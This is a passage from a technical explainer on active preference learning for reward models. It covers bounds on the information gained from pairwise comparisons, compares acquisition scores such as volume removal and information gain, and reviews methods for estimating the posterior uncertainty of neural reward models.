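*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows the same problem with pairs of distributions in which one gives an outcome probability τ and the other gives it τ². With τ = 0.01, the log-probabilities differ by 4.6, but the divergence is only 0.036 nats. As τ shrinks, the difference in log-probabilities grows without limit while the divergence goes to zero. The paper recovers a bound by keeping all probabilities above some minimum, which for a comparison amounts to bounding Δ.

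The upper bound has no such condition, because the slope of σ is at most 1/4 everywhere. If Var(Δ) is small, the answer can't carry much information, however large the rewards are. A learner can therefore drop pairs with a tiny variance, but it has to check where Δ lies before assuming that a pair with a huge variance is informative.

This matters for real data because unanimous answers don't set an upper limit on Δ. Suppose ten annotators have compared two replies and all picked a. The probability of ten such answers is 0.94 if Δ is 5 and almost exactly 1 if Δ is 10. The answers hardly distinguish the two values, so the posterior depends mostly on the prior. If the prior gives 5 and 10 probability 1/2 each, Var(Δ) is still about 6 after the ten answers, but an eleventh would add only 0.002 nats of information.

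Li and Xu describe the corresponding problem for a single fitted model. When some choice of weights agrees with every answer, the likelihood keeps rising as those weights grow, so no finite weights maximize it. Statisticians often get a finite estimate by adding a penalty, a prior or a fixed limit on the weights. Li and Xu point out that this constraint then mostly determines the size of the estimate along the direction in which the weights would otherwise grow without limit.

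In theoretical work, B also usually comes from a fixed limit on the weights, which someone has to choose in advance. A large limit makes κ tiny, while a small one may exclude the true reward function. The proof still holds in that case, but it applies to a posterior over candidates that don't include the true one.

Because the logistic curve σ flattens at its ends, its inverse becomes arbitrarily steep near 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues encountered this problem when they converted estimated choice probabilities back into rewards, since a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 can become a large error in the reward. They conclude that comparisons should use items whose rewards are fairly close.

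### A bound without a fixed range

We can avoid choosing B, but the argument becomes more complicated. The slope of σ falls as we move away from zero, but moving a distance u never multiplies it by less than e^−u. Statisticians call this kind of property self-concordance, and Li and Xu use it to analyse fitted BTL models without limiting the weights in advance.

Let m again be the reward difference with σ(m) = E[P], and let D be the distance between Δ and m. Adding up the curvature of ψ between the two points gives

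information gain ≥ σ′(m) × E[1 − (1 + D)e^−D]

This holds for any posterior, including one in which Δ is normally distributed and so unbounded. For small D the expression in brackets is close to D²/2, so the bound behaves like a variance. For large D the expression levels off at 1, just as the true information levels off at one bit.

When Δ is +10 or −10, this bound guarantees a gain of 0.25 nats, compared with 0.002 from the bound with κ/2. The true gain is 0.69 nats. When Δ is +1 or −1, this bound guarantees 0.066 nats, which is worse than the 0.098 from the bound with κ/2, so it is mainly useful for wide posteriors.

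### When the posterior is narrow

After many answers, the plausible values of Δ may lie close together. The slope of σ is then nearly the same at all of them, so the upper and lower bounds meet:

information gain ≈ ½ × σ′(mean of Δ) × Var(Δ)

The information per unit of variance is 1/8 of a nat for a mean of 0, and 0.098, 0.052 and 0.0088 nats for means of 1, 2 and 4. The last three are the values of κ/2 in the first table. A posterior can therefore get arbitrarily close to the lower bound by concentrating near Δ = B, and to the upper bound by concentrating near zero, so neither κ/2 nor 1/8 can be improved without further assumptions.

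The approximation works well even for posteriors that aren't very narrow. If Δ is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, it gives 0.031 nats and the exact gain is 0.030. For +2 or +4, it gives 0.0226 and the exact gain is 0.0223. For +1 or −1, it is 13% too high. It breaks down when the posterior covers both steep and flat parts of the curve. For +4 or −4, it gives 2 nats, but one binary preference can give at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

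The formula separates two reasons a comparison may provide little information. The learner may already know Δ accurately, or Δ may be so far from zero that the annotator's choice is nearly certain. Collecting more data on other comparisons may fix the second problem only if it moves the mean of Δ.

### How consistent the annotators are

Many papers write the choice probability as σ(βΔ), where β is the inverse of the noise scale s from the derivation of the BTL model. A larger β means more consistent annotators.

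All the earlier formulas apply if we replace Δ with βΔ. The variance becomes β² Var(Δ) and the range becomes −βB to βB, so

½ × β² × κ(βB) × Var(Δ) ≤ information gain ≤ (β²/8) × Var(Δ)

where κ(βB) = 1/(2 + e^(βB) + e^(−βB)). Because β, like s, can't be separated from the scale of the rewards, a variance of 4 with β = 0.5 and a variance of 1 with β = 1 describe equally informative queries, provided the means scale in the same way. Quoting the posterior variance of a reward difference without the value of β therefore says little.

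Whether more consistent annotators give more informative answers depends on what the learner is unsure about. The table gives the exact information gain in nats for two pairs of equally likely values.

| β | Δ is +1 or −1 | Δ is +1 or +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.0068 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.653 | 0.0022 |

More consistent annotators always help a learner that doesn't know which item is better. But if the learner knows that a is better and wants to know by how much, very consistent annotators are nearly useless, because they pick a every time. The size of the difference shows up only in how often annotators pick the wrong item. For a narrow posterior with a nonzero mean, the approximation ½ × β² × σ′(β × mean) × Var(Δ) is largest when β times the mean is about 2.4 in absolute value, meaning annotators pick the better item 92% of the time.

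For large β, the guaranteed information per unit of variance falls roughly like β²e^(−βB). Earlier performance guarantees for logistic bandits worsened exponentially with β for a similar reason. Dong and Van Roy objected that learning should get easier as β grows, because payoffs become almost deterministic. Their objection is right for an agent that only needs to find good actions, which mostly requires knowing the sign of ⟨x, θ⟩. It doesn't apply to someone who wants an accurate estimate of Δ itself, as the right-hand column of the table illustrates.

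The exponential factor enters only when we convert the variance of P into the variance of Δ. Gouverneur and colleagues skip this conversion and stop at 2 Var(P). They also measure the agent's losses in choice probabilities, and obtain a guarantee that grows far more slowly with β.

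## Which uncertainty should be measured: of the reward, the reward difference or the choice?

A learner that can't ask every candidate query needs a way to rank them, called an acquisition score. Information gain is the natural score if the aim is to learn the reward function. The learner could also rank queries by its uncertainty about the two rewards, their difference Δ, the choice probability P, or the answer itself, and these scores can produce very different rankings.

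The table compares them for five queries. Where it lists two possibilities, they are equally likely. In the last three rows the learner knows that r(b) is 0, so all the uncertainty is about r(a). Entropy and information gain are in nats.

| What the learner believes | Var(r(a)) + Var(r(b)) | Var(Δ) | Var(P) | Predictive entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards are 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
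| Both rewards are +2, or both are −2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Δ is +3 or −3 | 9 | 9 | 0.205 | 0.693 | 0.502 |
| Δ is 3 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.124 | 0.0088 |
| Δ is +0.2 or −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.693 | 0.0050 |

Every score ranks the ±3 query first, but predictive entropy ties it with three others, two of which are worthless. Only Var(Δ) ranks the remaining queries in the same order as information gain, and it would no longer do so if the fourth query's possible values of Δ were 5 and 7 instead of 3 and 5.

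### Two uncertain rewards can have a certain difference

The bounds on information gain use the variance of the reward difference, and

Var(Δ) = Var(r(a)) + Var(r(b)) − 2 Cov(r(a), r(b))

The covariance is positive when the reward functions that score a highly also tend to score b highly. In the second row it is 4, so Var(Δ) is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. It is uncertain whether the two replies are good or bad, but they are certain to be equally good, so comparing them would provide no further information about their rewards.

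Replies to the same prompt often have a lot in common, so large covariances between their rewards should be common. In the earlier example, the reward is a weighted sum of length (in hundreds of words) and number of factual errors. Suppose the learner's uncertainties about the two weights are independent, each with variance 1. A short reply with features (1, 0) then has a reward variance of 1, and a long reply with features (3, 1) has a reward variance of 10. Their covariance is 3, so Var(Δ) = 1 + 10 − 2 × 3 = 5.

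If we replace the short reply with an error-free one of the same length as the other, (3, 0), its reward variance is 9, and the two variances add up to 19 instead of 11. But the covariance is also 9, so Var(Δ) drops to 1. The uncertainty about the weight on length cancels, and the learner can only learn about the weight on errors from the answer. A learner that ranked pairs by the variance of single rewards would pick this second pair.

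Pairwise comparisons may never remove some of the variance in a single reward. Suppose the prior gives r(a) and r(b) independent normal distributions with variance 1. Comparing a with b provides evidence about their difference but none about their sum, which keeps its variance of 2 however many annotators answer. Var(Δ) can therefore shrink to almost nothing while each reward still has a variance of at least 0.5. A learner that chooses pairs by the variance of individual rewards could keep asking about a and b long after it has learned their difference.

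Adding the two reward variances can also underestimate Var(Δ). Suppose one reply has a reward of 1.5 and the other −1.5, and the learner considers either order equally likely. Each reward then has a variance of 2.25, and their covariance is −2.25. The variances add up to 4.5, but Var(Δ) is 9, which is the maximum because Var(Δ) is never more than twice the sum of the two variances. Since the information gain is at most one eighth of Var(Δ), it is at most a quarter of that sum. The learner can therefore safely skip a pair if both rewards have a small variance. If the variances are large, it has to look at the covariance too.

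The variances of the two rewards add up to Var(Δ) when the rewards are uncorrelated or the learner already knows one of them. The second case arises when the learner compares every new reply with one reference reply and defines that reply's reward as zero. If it then compares two of the new replies with each other, Var(Δ) also depends on the covariance of their rewards.

### A wide range of rewards, but only one likely answer

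Var(Δ) accounts for the covariance but not for where Δ lies. It is 25 times larger when Δ is either 3 or 5 than when Δ is ±0.2, yet the information gain is only 1.8 times larger. The annotator picks *a* 95% of the time when Δ is 3 and more than 99% of the time when Δ is 5. The query is saturated: every plausible Δ lies on the nearly flat part of the logistic curve, so even a large change in reward hardly changes the answer.

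A simple correction is to multiply the variance by half the slope of the curve at the mean of Δ, as in the narrow-posterior approximation. This gives 0.0088 nats for the query at 3 or 5 and 0.0050 nats for the query at ±0.2, which match the exact gains. The correction fails for the ±3 query, where it gives 1.1 nats, because that posterior is too wide for the approximation.

The same slope appears in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), which trains reward networks with an extended Kalman filter. The filter keeps a normal approximation to the posterior and updates it after each answer. It replaces the logistic curve with its tangent at the current estimate, so the update shrinks with the slope there, and the weights hardly change when the prediction strongly favors one answer.

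Zhou and Biyik's filter also assumes the same amount of noise in every answer, whereas under the BTL model a lopsided query has much less noise than an even one. A surprising answer to a lopsided query therefore has little effect on the filter, though an exact Bayesian update would give it a lot of weight. They chose the noise level to allow for mistaken labels, and giving surprising answers somewhat less weight is reasonable for that purpose.

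### Why the variance of the choice isn't quite the information

Var(P) avoids both problems because it is zero in the first two rows and small for the saturated query. But it understates how informative the saturated query is. Var(P) is six times larger for the ±0.2 query than for the query at 3 or 5, even though the query at 3 or 5 has the larger information gain.

The discrepancy arises because the entropy curve h bends more sharply near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Write p for the average choice probability E[P]. If P stays close to p, the curve's second derivative at p, −1/(p(1 − p)), gives

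information gain ≈ Var(P) / (2p(1 − p))

For the last three rows of the table, the formula gives 0.41, 0.0079 and 0.0050 nats. These values are 18% too low for ±3, 11% too low for 3 or 5, and almost exact for ±0.2. When p is one half, the gain is about 2 Var(P), the same as the lower bound from Pinsker's inequality. When p is 0.973, as in the saturated query, the formula gives 19 Var(P).

The denominator has a natural meaning. Record the answer as 1 if the annotator picks a and 0 otherwise. Its variance is p(1 − p), which splits into two parts:

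p(1 − p) = Var(P) + E[P(1 − P)]

Var(P) comes from the learner's ignorance of the reward function, and E[P(1 − P)] comes from the annotator's own randomness. The information gain is roughly half the share of the choice's variance that comes from ignorance. That share is 1.6% for the query whose reward difference is 3 or 5, and 1.0% for the query whose difference is ±0.2.

The annotator picks b 4.7% of the time if Δ is 3 and 0.7% of the time if it is 5. The first rate is only four percentage points higher, but it is seven times as large, so an answer of b raises the probability that Δ is 3 from 50% to 88%. An answer of a lowers it to 49%. About 98% of the expected information comes from the answer b, which has a probability of less than 3% under the learner's prior.

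This makes the information easy to lose, because a careless click looks exactly like a rare but genuine choice of b. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the gain from the query at 3 or 5 falls from 0.0088 to 0.0025 nats, while the gain from the ±0.2 query falls only from 0.0050 to 0.0040. The ±0.2 query becomes the more informative of the two once random answers exceed about 4%. Var(P) therefore ranks the queries wrongly for annotators who follow the BTL model exactly, but correctly for somewhat careless ones. Its low scores for lopsided queries are probably a minor fault and may sometimes be an advantage.

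### Volume removal

Predictive entropy has a different weakness, which is that it scores ties highest, and a popular method in robotics shares it. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used a program that constructed pairs of trajectories for a simulated car in traffic and asked which was better. The program looked for the pair whose answer would remove the most volume from the space of possible reward functions. In their driving experiments, this method learned the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their queries or didn't construct new ones.

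If the annotator never makes mistakes, each answer rules out every reward function that predicted the other answer, and a good query rules out about half of the remaining reward functions whichever answer is given. With a noisy annotator, an answer only lowers the weights of reward functions in Bayes' rule, and the volume removed is the total weight lost before rescaling.

For a pair, the calculation is short. If the annotator picks a, which has probability p, the remaining weight is p and the loss is 1 − p. If the annotator picks b, the loss is p. On average,

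volume removed = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This depends only on the average choice probability p and is largest when p is one half, so for two-option queries it ranks pairs in the same order as predictive entropy.

Now compare an item with itself. Every reward function gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves every weight and the learner records that half the volume has gone. But the weights still have to be rescaled to sum to one, and after that the posterior is exactly what it was before. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this useless query achieves the highest possible score, 1 − 1/K for a query with K options. (Their proof averages squared probabilities where the score squares the averages, but the same limit applies, so the result stands.)

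Splitting p(1 − p) as above shows that the volume removed is 2 Var(P) plus twice the annotator's randomness. If annotators never erred, the second term would be zero and the method would work as its designers intended. When the two items are identical, Var(P) is zero and only the second term remains.

According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal still worked because the search for trajectories tends to get stuck before it reaches the best score, and the queries where it stops may be more informative than the identical pair.

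Another partial remedy is to let people answer "about equal", so that a tie has one likely answer. In the researchers' simulations, this improved volume removal, and the identical pair no longer had the top score. With the threshold they used, two identical items would get "about equal" 46% of the time and each of the other answers 27% of the time. This gives a score of 0.64, which is still close to the maximum of 0.67 for three possible answers.

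### Replacing volume with information

Bıyık and colleagues switched to information gain, which gives a pair of identical options the lowest possible score. The switch adds almost no computation, because both scores use the same posterior samples and the work needed to compute them grows at the same rate.

They first compared the two scores in four simulated environments, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions and a pool of 500,000 candidate queries. Information gain led to faster learning of the reward in all four, whether or not "about equal" was an option. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than with random queries.

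They then ran a study with people. Fifteen participants compared trajectories in a driving simulator and in a simulation of a robot tossing an object into baskets, and twelve compared the movements of a real Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen each question.

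After every question, participants rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale, and they found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). With these questions, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the two options apart, and the difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end of the two simulations, they saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one for the reward learned with information gain (p < 0.05).

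This is decent evidence that volume removal selects needlessly hard questions. But the groups were small, and the researchers had asked everyone to rank the relevant features beforehand, which may have made the answers more consistent than usual. The study with people also didn't include a group of randomly chosen questions, so it can't show that choosing questions by information gain is better than choosing them at random.

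*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), an extended version of the work, withdraws the 2019 paper's claim that a learner which always asks the most informative next query comes close to the best possible sequence. It does so because information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, the property that a query never becomes more valuable in light of earlier answers. Volume removal has a guarantee of this kind, but it concerns the weight lost before rescaling, and the identical pair shows that a learner can lose a lot of that weight without learning anything.

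Both versions also use information gain to decide when to stop. Each query is given a penalty, such as for the annotator's time, and the learner stops when no query's expected gain exceeds its penalty. The other scores are harder to use this way, because a penalty in nats has no obvious equivalent in units of Var(P) or volume. The researchers call the rule optimal, but their proof assumes that the later queries are fixed in advance. When the learner adapts its queries to the answers, two queries may be worth asking together even if neither is worth asking alone.

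### When a simpler score is enough

A learner that already has samples from the posterior saves little computation by using a simpler score, because it can calculate Var(P), predictive entropy and information gain from the same sampled choice probabilities. It saves more by first using the variances of single rewards to discard replies whose rewards it already knows, since 10,000 replies to one prompt have only 10,000 such variances but form about 50 million pairs. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the posterior of the weights is roughly normal, the learner can also calculate the mean and variance of each Δ without sampling.

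Var(P) is a good substitute for information gain when the average choice probabilities aren't extreme. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the factor that converts Var(P) to approximate information gain ranges only from 2 to 3.1. Var(Δ) with the slope correction works when the posterior of each Δ is narrow. Predictive entropy and volume removal work when annotators are about equally random on every candidate pair, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking. This is a strong assumption when the pairs range from near-ties to obvious mismatches.

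Many experiments use another score, usually called disagreement. It is f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of sampled reward models that score a higher than the other item. This would equal Var(P) if annotators never made mistakes. Disagreement ignores the size of the reward difference, so the ±0.2 and ±3 queries both get the maximum of 0.25, though the ±3 query gives a hundred times as much information. The score is also coarse for small ensembles, with only three possible values for five networks.

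Experiments haven't settled how much the choice of score matters. Zhou and Biyik compared three scores on 12 simulated control tasks, using five methods of approximating the posterior. They ranked information gain first, disagreement second and predictive entropy third. Judging by the learning curves, only information gain made active selection at least as good as random selection with all five methods. Their significance tests were less favourable, showing clear gains for three methods, a doubtful gain for the Kalman filter (p = 0.077) and no gain for dropout. The simulated annotators also followed the BTL model, which suits information gain.

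Shin and colleagues, by contrast, found that ensemble disagreement did best overall when they compared disagreement and information gain, each with ensembles and with dropout. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, compared pairwise information gain with volume removal in six small grid worlds where a misleading feature usually went along with the true goal. Information gain had a higher average return on only two of the six, and both methods were often statistically indistinguishable from standard training without active selection. With five runs per task and large differences between runs, the test could have missed a moderate advantage for either score.

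## How is the posterior variance of a neural reward model estimated, and can it be trusted?

The bounds on information gain use the variance of the reward difference Δ under the true posterior. For a neural network, finding that posterior would mean scoring every possible setting of millions or billions of weights by how well it fits the answers, which nobody can do. Engineers instead approximate the posterior with either a handful of trained networks or a normal distribution over some of the weights, and compute the variance of Δ from that.

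The inequalities also hold for the substitute distribution, since they hold for any distribution over reward functions. But they then bound how much information a learner with exactly those beliefs would gain from an answer. If the substitute is too narrow on some topic, the learner will calculate a tiny gain for every query about that topic and never select one.

### Training several reward models

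The most common substitute is an ensemble. Engineers train K networks on the same answers, giving each one different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They then compute Δ for a candidate pair in every network and take the variance:

Var(Δ) ≈ Σ (Δₖ − average Δ)² / (K − 1)

The networks should agree on Δ where the answers determine it and differ where their starting weights matter more. But the spread of their estimates is not guaranteed to equal the posterior variance.

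Training many separate language models takes too much compute, so ensemble members usually share most of their weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models, covers two such designs. One trains several small networks, called heads, on the features from a single frozen language model. The other uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network's layers, and trains a separate set for each member.

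Ensemble members that share a frozen backbone all miss any difference between replies that its features don't capture. If two replies have identical features, every head gives them the same reward, so Var(Δ) is zero however different the replies are.

Even fine-tuning every weight may not produce enough variety when all ensemble members start from the same pre-trained model. Gleave and Irving (2022) found this problem in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained a reward model on a large set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its choice probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on choices drawn from those probabilities and checked whether pairs with a larger Var(P) also had larger errors. The rank correlation was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42.

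Even an exact posterior wouldn't give a correlation of 1, because the variance predicts the average squared error, and the error on any one pair may be small by chance. Still, a correlation of 0.36 is low. Gleave and Irving suspect this is because the models in the ensemble share a starting point, but they didn't test ensembles of separately pre-trained models.

The networks in an ensemble can also disagree in ways that don't affect preferences, because comparisons leave the constant in a reward function undetermined and each network can learn a different one. Suppose three networks give one reply rewards of 1, 4 and −2, and give another 0, 3 and −3. Each reply's reward has a variance of 9, but Δ is 1 in every network, so its variance is zero. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty on the square of r(a) + r(b) during training, which pulls the rewards towards zero and keeps the constants close together.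 A learner that computes Δ within each network before taking the variance doesn't need this penalty.

With few networks in the ensemble, the variance estimate is also noisy. If the networks' values of Δ were independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimate from five networks would be more than 2.4 times the true variance for one pair in 20, and less than a fifth of it for another one in 20. With 100 networks, the estimate would be more than 25% too high for only about one pair in 20. A learner that picks the highest-scoring pair from thousands will tend to pick one whose variance is overestimated.

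### Random prior networks and epistemic neural networks

Networks with different starting weights can still make similar predictions about replies unlike any in the data. To keep them apart, engineers can add a random prior network to each member:

reward in member k = trainable network k + fixed random network k

Training adjusts only the trainable part of each member, until the sum of the two parts fits the answers. Suppose the fixed parts of three members put Δ at 2, −1 and 0.5 for some familiar pair, and the answers imply that Δ is 1. The trainable parts then learn corrections of −1, 2 and 0.5. They have learned no such corrections for an unfamiliar pair, so the members' estimates still differ. The engineers must choose the scale of the fixed parts' random outputs, and that choice largely determines the variance far from the data.

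An epistemic neural network produces many reward functions from a single network by taking an extra random input, called the index. Each value of the index gives one reward function. An ensemble is the special case in which the index is the number of the ensemble member.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a cheap version called an epinet, a small network added to a large one:

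reward = base(item) + learnable(features, index) + fixed(item, index)

At each training step, the program draws several indices and adjusts the base and learnable parts to fit the data for all of them. To estimate Var(Δ), it draws many indices, scores both items with each one, and takes the variance of the score differences. The epinet in the paper had an index of eight numbers and two hidden layers of 15 units. On artificial classification problems, it matched large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation. A small random network generated the data for these problems, which are much simpler than judging text. However, Google DeepMind has since used epistemic networks to choose comparisons for language models.

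### Dropout

Dropout randomly switches off units in a network, normally only during training. If it stays on during prediction, each pattern of missing units gives a different reward function, and the variance of Δ across many patterns serves as the estimate of its posterior variance. Both items must be scored with the same pattern, or the variance will also include differences between patterns.

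The resulting variance doesn't have to shrink as answers accumulate. Suppose Δ depends on a single unit, which dropout switches off in 30% of passes and scales up in the rest to preserve the average. Δ is then zero in 30% of passes and 1.43 times its average in the others. Its variance is 0.43 times the square of its average, however many answers have been collected. A large network can spread a prediction over many units, which weakens the effect, but the dropout rate still influences the variance.

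Zhou and Biyik compared dropout with an ensemble and their own method, using between 5 and 150 sampled networks. Dropout predicted held-out answers worst at every number tested.

### A normal distribution over the last layer

The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away. For a large network, engineers usually apply it only to the last layer. The reward is then a weighted sum of features, so its variance can be calculated with a formula.

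Write dᵢ for the difference between the feature vectors of the two items in past query i, Δᵢ for their fitted reward difference, and λ for the strength of a normal prior on the weights. The curvature of the fit is the Hessian matrix

H = λI + Σ σ′(Δᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and dᵢdᵢᵀ is the table of products of the entries of dᵢ. The inverse of H approximates the covariance matrix of the weights. For a new pair with feature difference d,

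Var(Δ) ≈ dᵀH⁻¹d

Suppose again that the features are length in hundreds of words and number of factual errors, with λ = 1. The learner has 100 answers about pairs that differ only by one error, and the fitted |Δ| is 2 for each. The slope σ′(2) is 0.105, so H is diagonal, with entries 1 for length and 1 + 100 × 0.105 = 11.5 for errors. The variance of Δ is 1/11.5 = 0.087 for another pair that differs only by one error. For a pair that differs only by 200 words, it is 2² / 1 = 4, the same as before the learner had any answers.

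*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the slopes σ′(Δᵢ), because they change whenever the fitted weights change, which would require recomputing the whole sum. Leaving them out gives a saturated comparison the same weight as an even one. In the example, the resulting variance is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is nearly nine times too small.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends the last-layer method as an alternative to ensembles because it needs only a single pass through the network to estimate the variance. But the method treats the features as fixed and correct. If the features miss what is new about an unfamiliar reply, d is small and so is the estimated variance, which makes the learner overconfident where it has little data. A normal curve also fits badly when annotators are nearly unanimous, because the likelihood then flattens on one side instead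 of falling.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used this method to choose replies for comparison. The language model Pythia-70M writes several replies to each prompt. The program draws one reward function from the approximate posterior and picks the reply with the highest reward under that function. To choose the second reply, it favours replies that are likely to win, takes the one with the largest Var(P) against the first, or uses a weighted mix of the two criteria.

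A separate preference model supplied the answers instead of people. The baseline compared two randomly chosen replies. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on unseen prompts.

| How the program chose the pair | 1,400 comparisons, average of 3 runs | 3,500 comparisons, 1 run |
|---|---|---|
| Rival with the largest Var(P) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mix | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Rival likely to win | 59.3% | 63.5% |
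| Two random replies | 56.1% | 54.9% |

Every version beat the baseline, by about three and a half percentage points in the smaller experiment. But the three ways of choosing a rival were almost tied in that experiment, so the advantage may come from picking strong replies out of a larger set and have little to do with the variance estimate. A version that chose strong replies without a posterior would have tested this. In the larger experiment, ignoring Var(P) worked best, but each version was run only once, so the ranking isn't reliable.

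The posterior was also very incomplete. Training changed about 6 million weights, but the Laplace approximation covered only about 512 and treated the rest as certain.

### Sampling in a subspace of the weights

Zhou and Biyik let weights in every layer vary, but only in certain combinations. Their network has two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A full covariance matrix would need more than 16 million entries. They cut this to 40,000 by restricting the posterior to 200 directions in the space of weights:

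weights = starting point + A × z

Here z is a list of 200 numbers and A is a fixed matrix that converts them into changes to all the weights.

To find the directions, they first train the network for 420 steps on eight labelled comparisons. They discard the first 20 steps and then save the weights at every other step, which gives 200 snapshots. They compute A from the snapshots using a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in a set of points. The extended Kalman filter then tracks z instead of all the weights.

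Any uncertainty outside the 200 directions counts as zero. Eight comparisons provide little information for choosing those directions, but the choice may not matter much. In a test on one task, random directions did about as well or better once the subspace was large enough.

To pick queries by information gain, the learner draws 100 values of z, converts each into a full network, and scores a pool of 150,000 pairs of movement clips. After 60 queries, the researchers measured how well the learner predicted the answers to 3,000 other queries. They ran each of the 12 tasks 12 times with simulated annotators.

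Averaged over the learning curve, the filter with active selection predicted answers better than active versions of a five-member ensemble, dropout and a Laplace approximation (p < 0.001 for each). It did about as well as Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer (p = 0.064), but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours. The filter did nearly as well with random queries, so most of its lead seems to come from how it learns rather than which queries it selects.

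The width of its posterior also depends on three settings that the researchers tuned: the initial variance, the assumed noise in each answer, and a small amount of variance added after every query so that the filter keeps learning. Performance was sensitive to all three. When the initial variance was too large and the assumed noise too small, predictions improved for a few queries and then got steadily worse.

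### Why good calibration isn't enough

A common check on a reward model is calibration. Among pairs where it predicts a 70% chance that the annotator picks the first item, annotators should pick that item 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* found average calibration errors below 0.1 for all four of its methods, though the smaller models were slightly overconfident when they made confident predictions.

But calibration only tests the average choice probability E[P]. A known tie and a query where Δ is +4 or −4 both give a prediction of 50%, and both predictions can be perfectly calibrated. The difference appears when two annotators answer the same query. If their answers are independent given the reward function, the probability that both pick a is

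E[P²] = E[P]² + Var(P)

This is 0.25 for the tie and 0.48 for the ±4 query. So we can check an estimate of Var(P) by collecting two answers for each of many pairs and counting how often they agree. Most preference data sets have only one answer per pair, so this check usually needs extra labels.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* reports the same gap between single and joint predictions. After tuning, most of the methods it tested predicted single outcomes about as well as an ordinary network with no uncertainty estimate. The methods differed clearly when predicting ten outcomes together, and those that did better at this also tended to make better decisions.

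*RewardUQ* also tests upper and lower limits on the choice probability, which is closer to a test of the variance. However, it calculates the limits on Δ by adding the uncertainties of the two rewards, which ignores their covariance. In the earlier example of two 300-word replies, one with an extra error, the rewards have standard deviations of 3 and 3.2, but Δ has a standard deviation of only 1, so adding the uncertainties would make the limits far too wide. Limits that wide are easy to satisfy, so the small errors the paper reports, below 0.01, are weak evidence about whether Var(Δ) is accurate.

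The same study found that no method was best everywhere and that the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that rely on frozen features did much better when those features came from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. This supports the worry about blind spots, since the quality of a last-layer posterior is limited by the quality of its features.

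*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* attributes some poor calibration to the labels, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference can produce the same recorded answer. This is a problem if the data collectors keep only the majority answer, but the BTL likelihood can still recover the strength of the preference if they keep individual answers.

### When people don't follow the BTL model

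Even an exact posterior can be wrong, because Bayes' rule uses the BTL model to interpret each answer. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies a, b, c from best to worst, 20% rank them b, c, a, and 20% rank them c, a, b. Each annotator is consistent. Overall, 80% prefer a to b, 80% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer a to c.

Under the BTL model, odds multiply, so odds of 4 to 1 for a over b and for b over c imply odds of 16 to 1 for a over c. The real odds are 1.5 to 1, so no single reward function fits all three odds.

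Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases, with enough data, training finds the reward function whose choice probabilities have the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true ones. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the fitted function depends on which pairs the learner asked about. The table shows this for the three replies, with the remaining queries split evenly between the other two pairs.

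| Share of queries comparing a with c | Fitted Δ between a and c | Predicted share preferring a | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.05 | 89% | 60% |
| One third | 1.15 | 76% | 60% |
| 80% | 0.53 | 63% | 60% |

An active learner chooses these proportions itself, so here its choices affect what it would eventually learn. If the BTL model held and the learner could represent the true rewards, they would affect only how fast it learns.

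The posterior variance does not show that the estimate is wrong. With 1,000 answers for each pair and a weak prior, the posterior for the difference between a and c is centred on 1.15 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, but the value that matches people's actual choices is 0.41. The learner calculates that another answer about this pair would provide only 0.0003 nats of information, although its prediction is off by 16 percentage points. This calculation is correct for a learner whose model of people is right. Here the model is wrong, so the small value means only that another answer would hardly change the posterior.

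Pukdee and colleagues saw the same pattern in an experiment with 16 artificial items. They altered a set of BTL choice probabilities so that no reward function could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting reward function the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the learned rewards approached that function with both the original and the altered probabilities. The average error in the choice probabilities fell from 0.07 to 0.03 when the BTL model held, but only from 0.10 to 0.07 when it didn't.

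They also give a condition under which the model must fit. If the data-generating process draws the preferred and rejected replies to each prompt independently, some reward function reproduces all the choice probabilities. Data sets in which someone creates the better reply by editing the worse one break this condition, and Pukdee and colleagues treat that as a warning sign.

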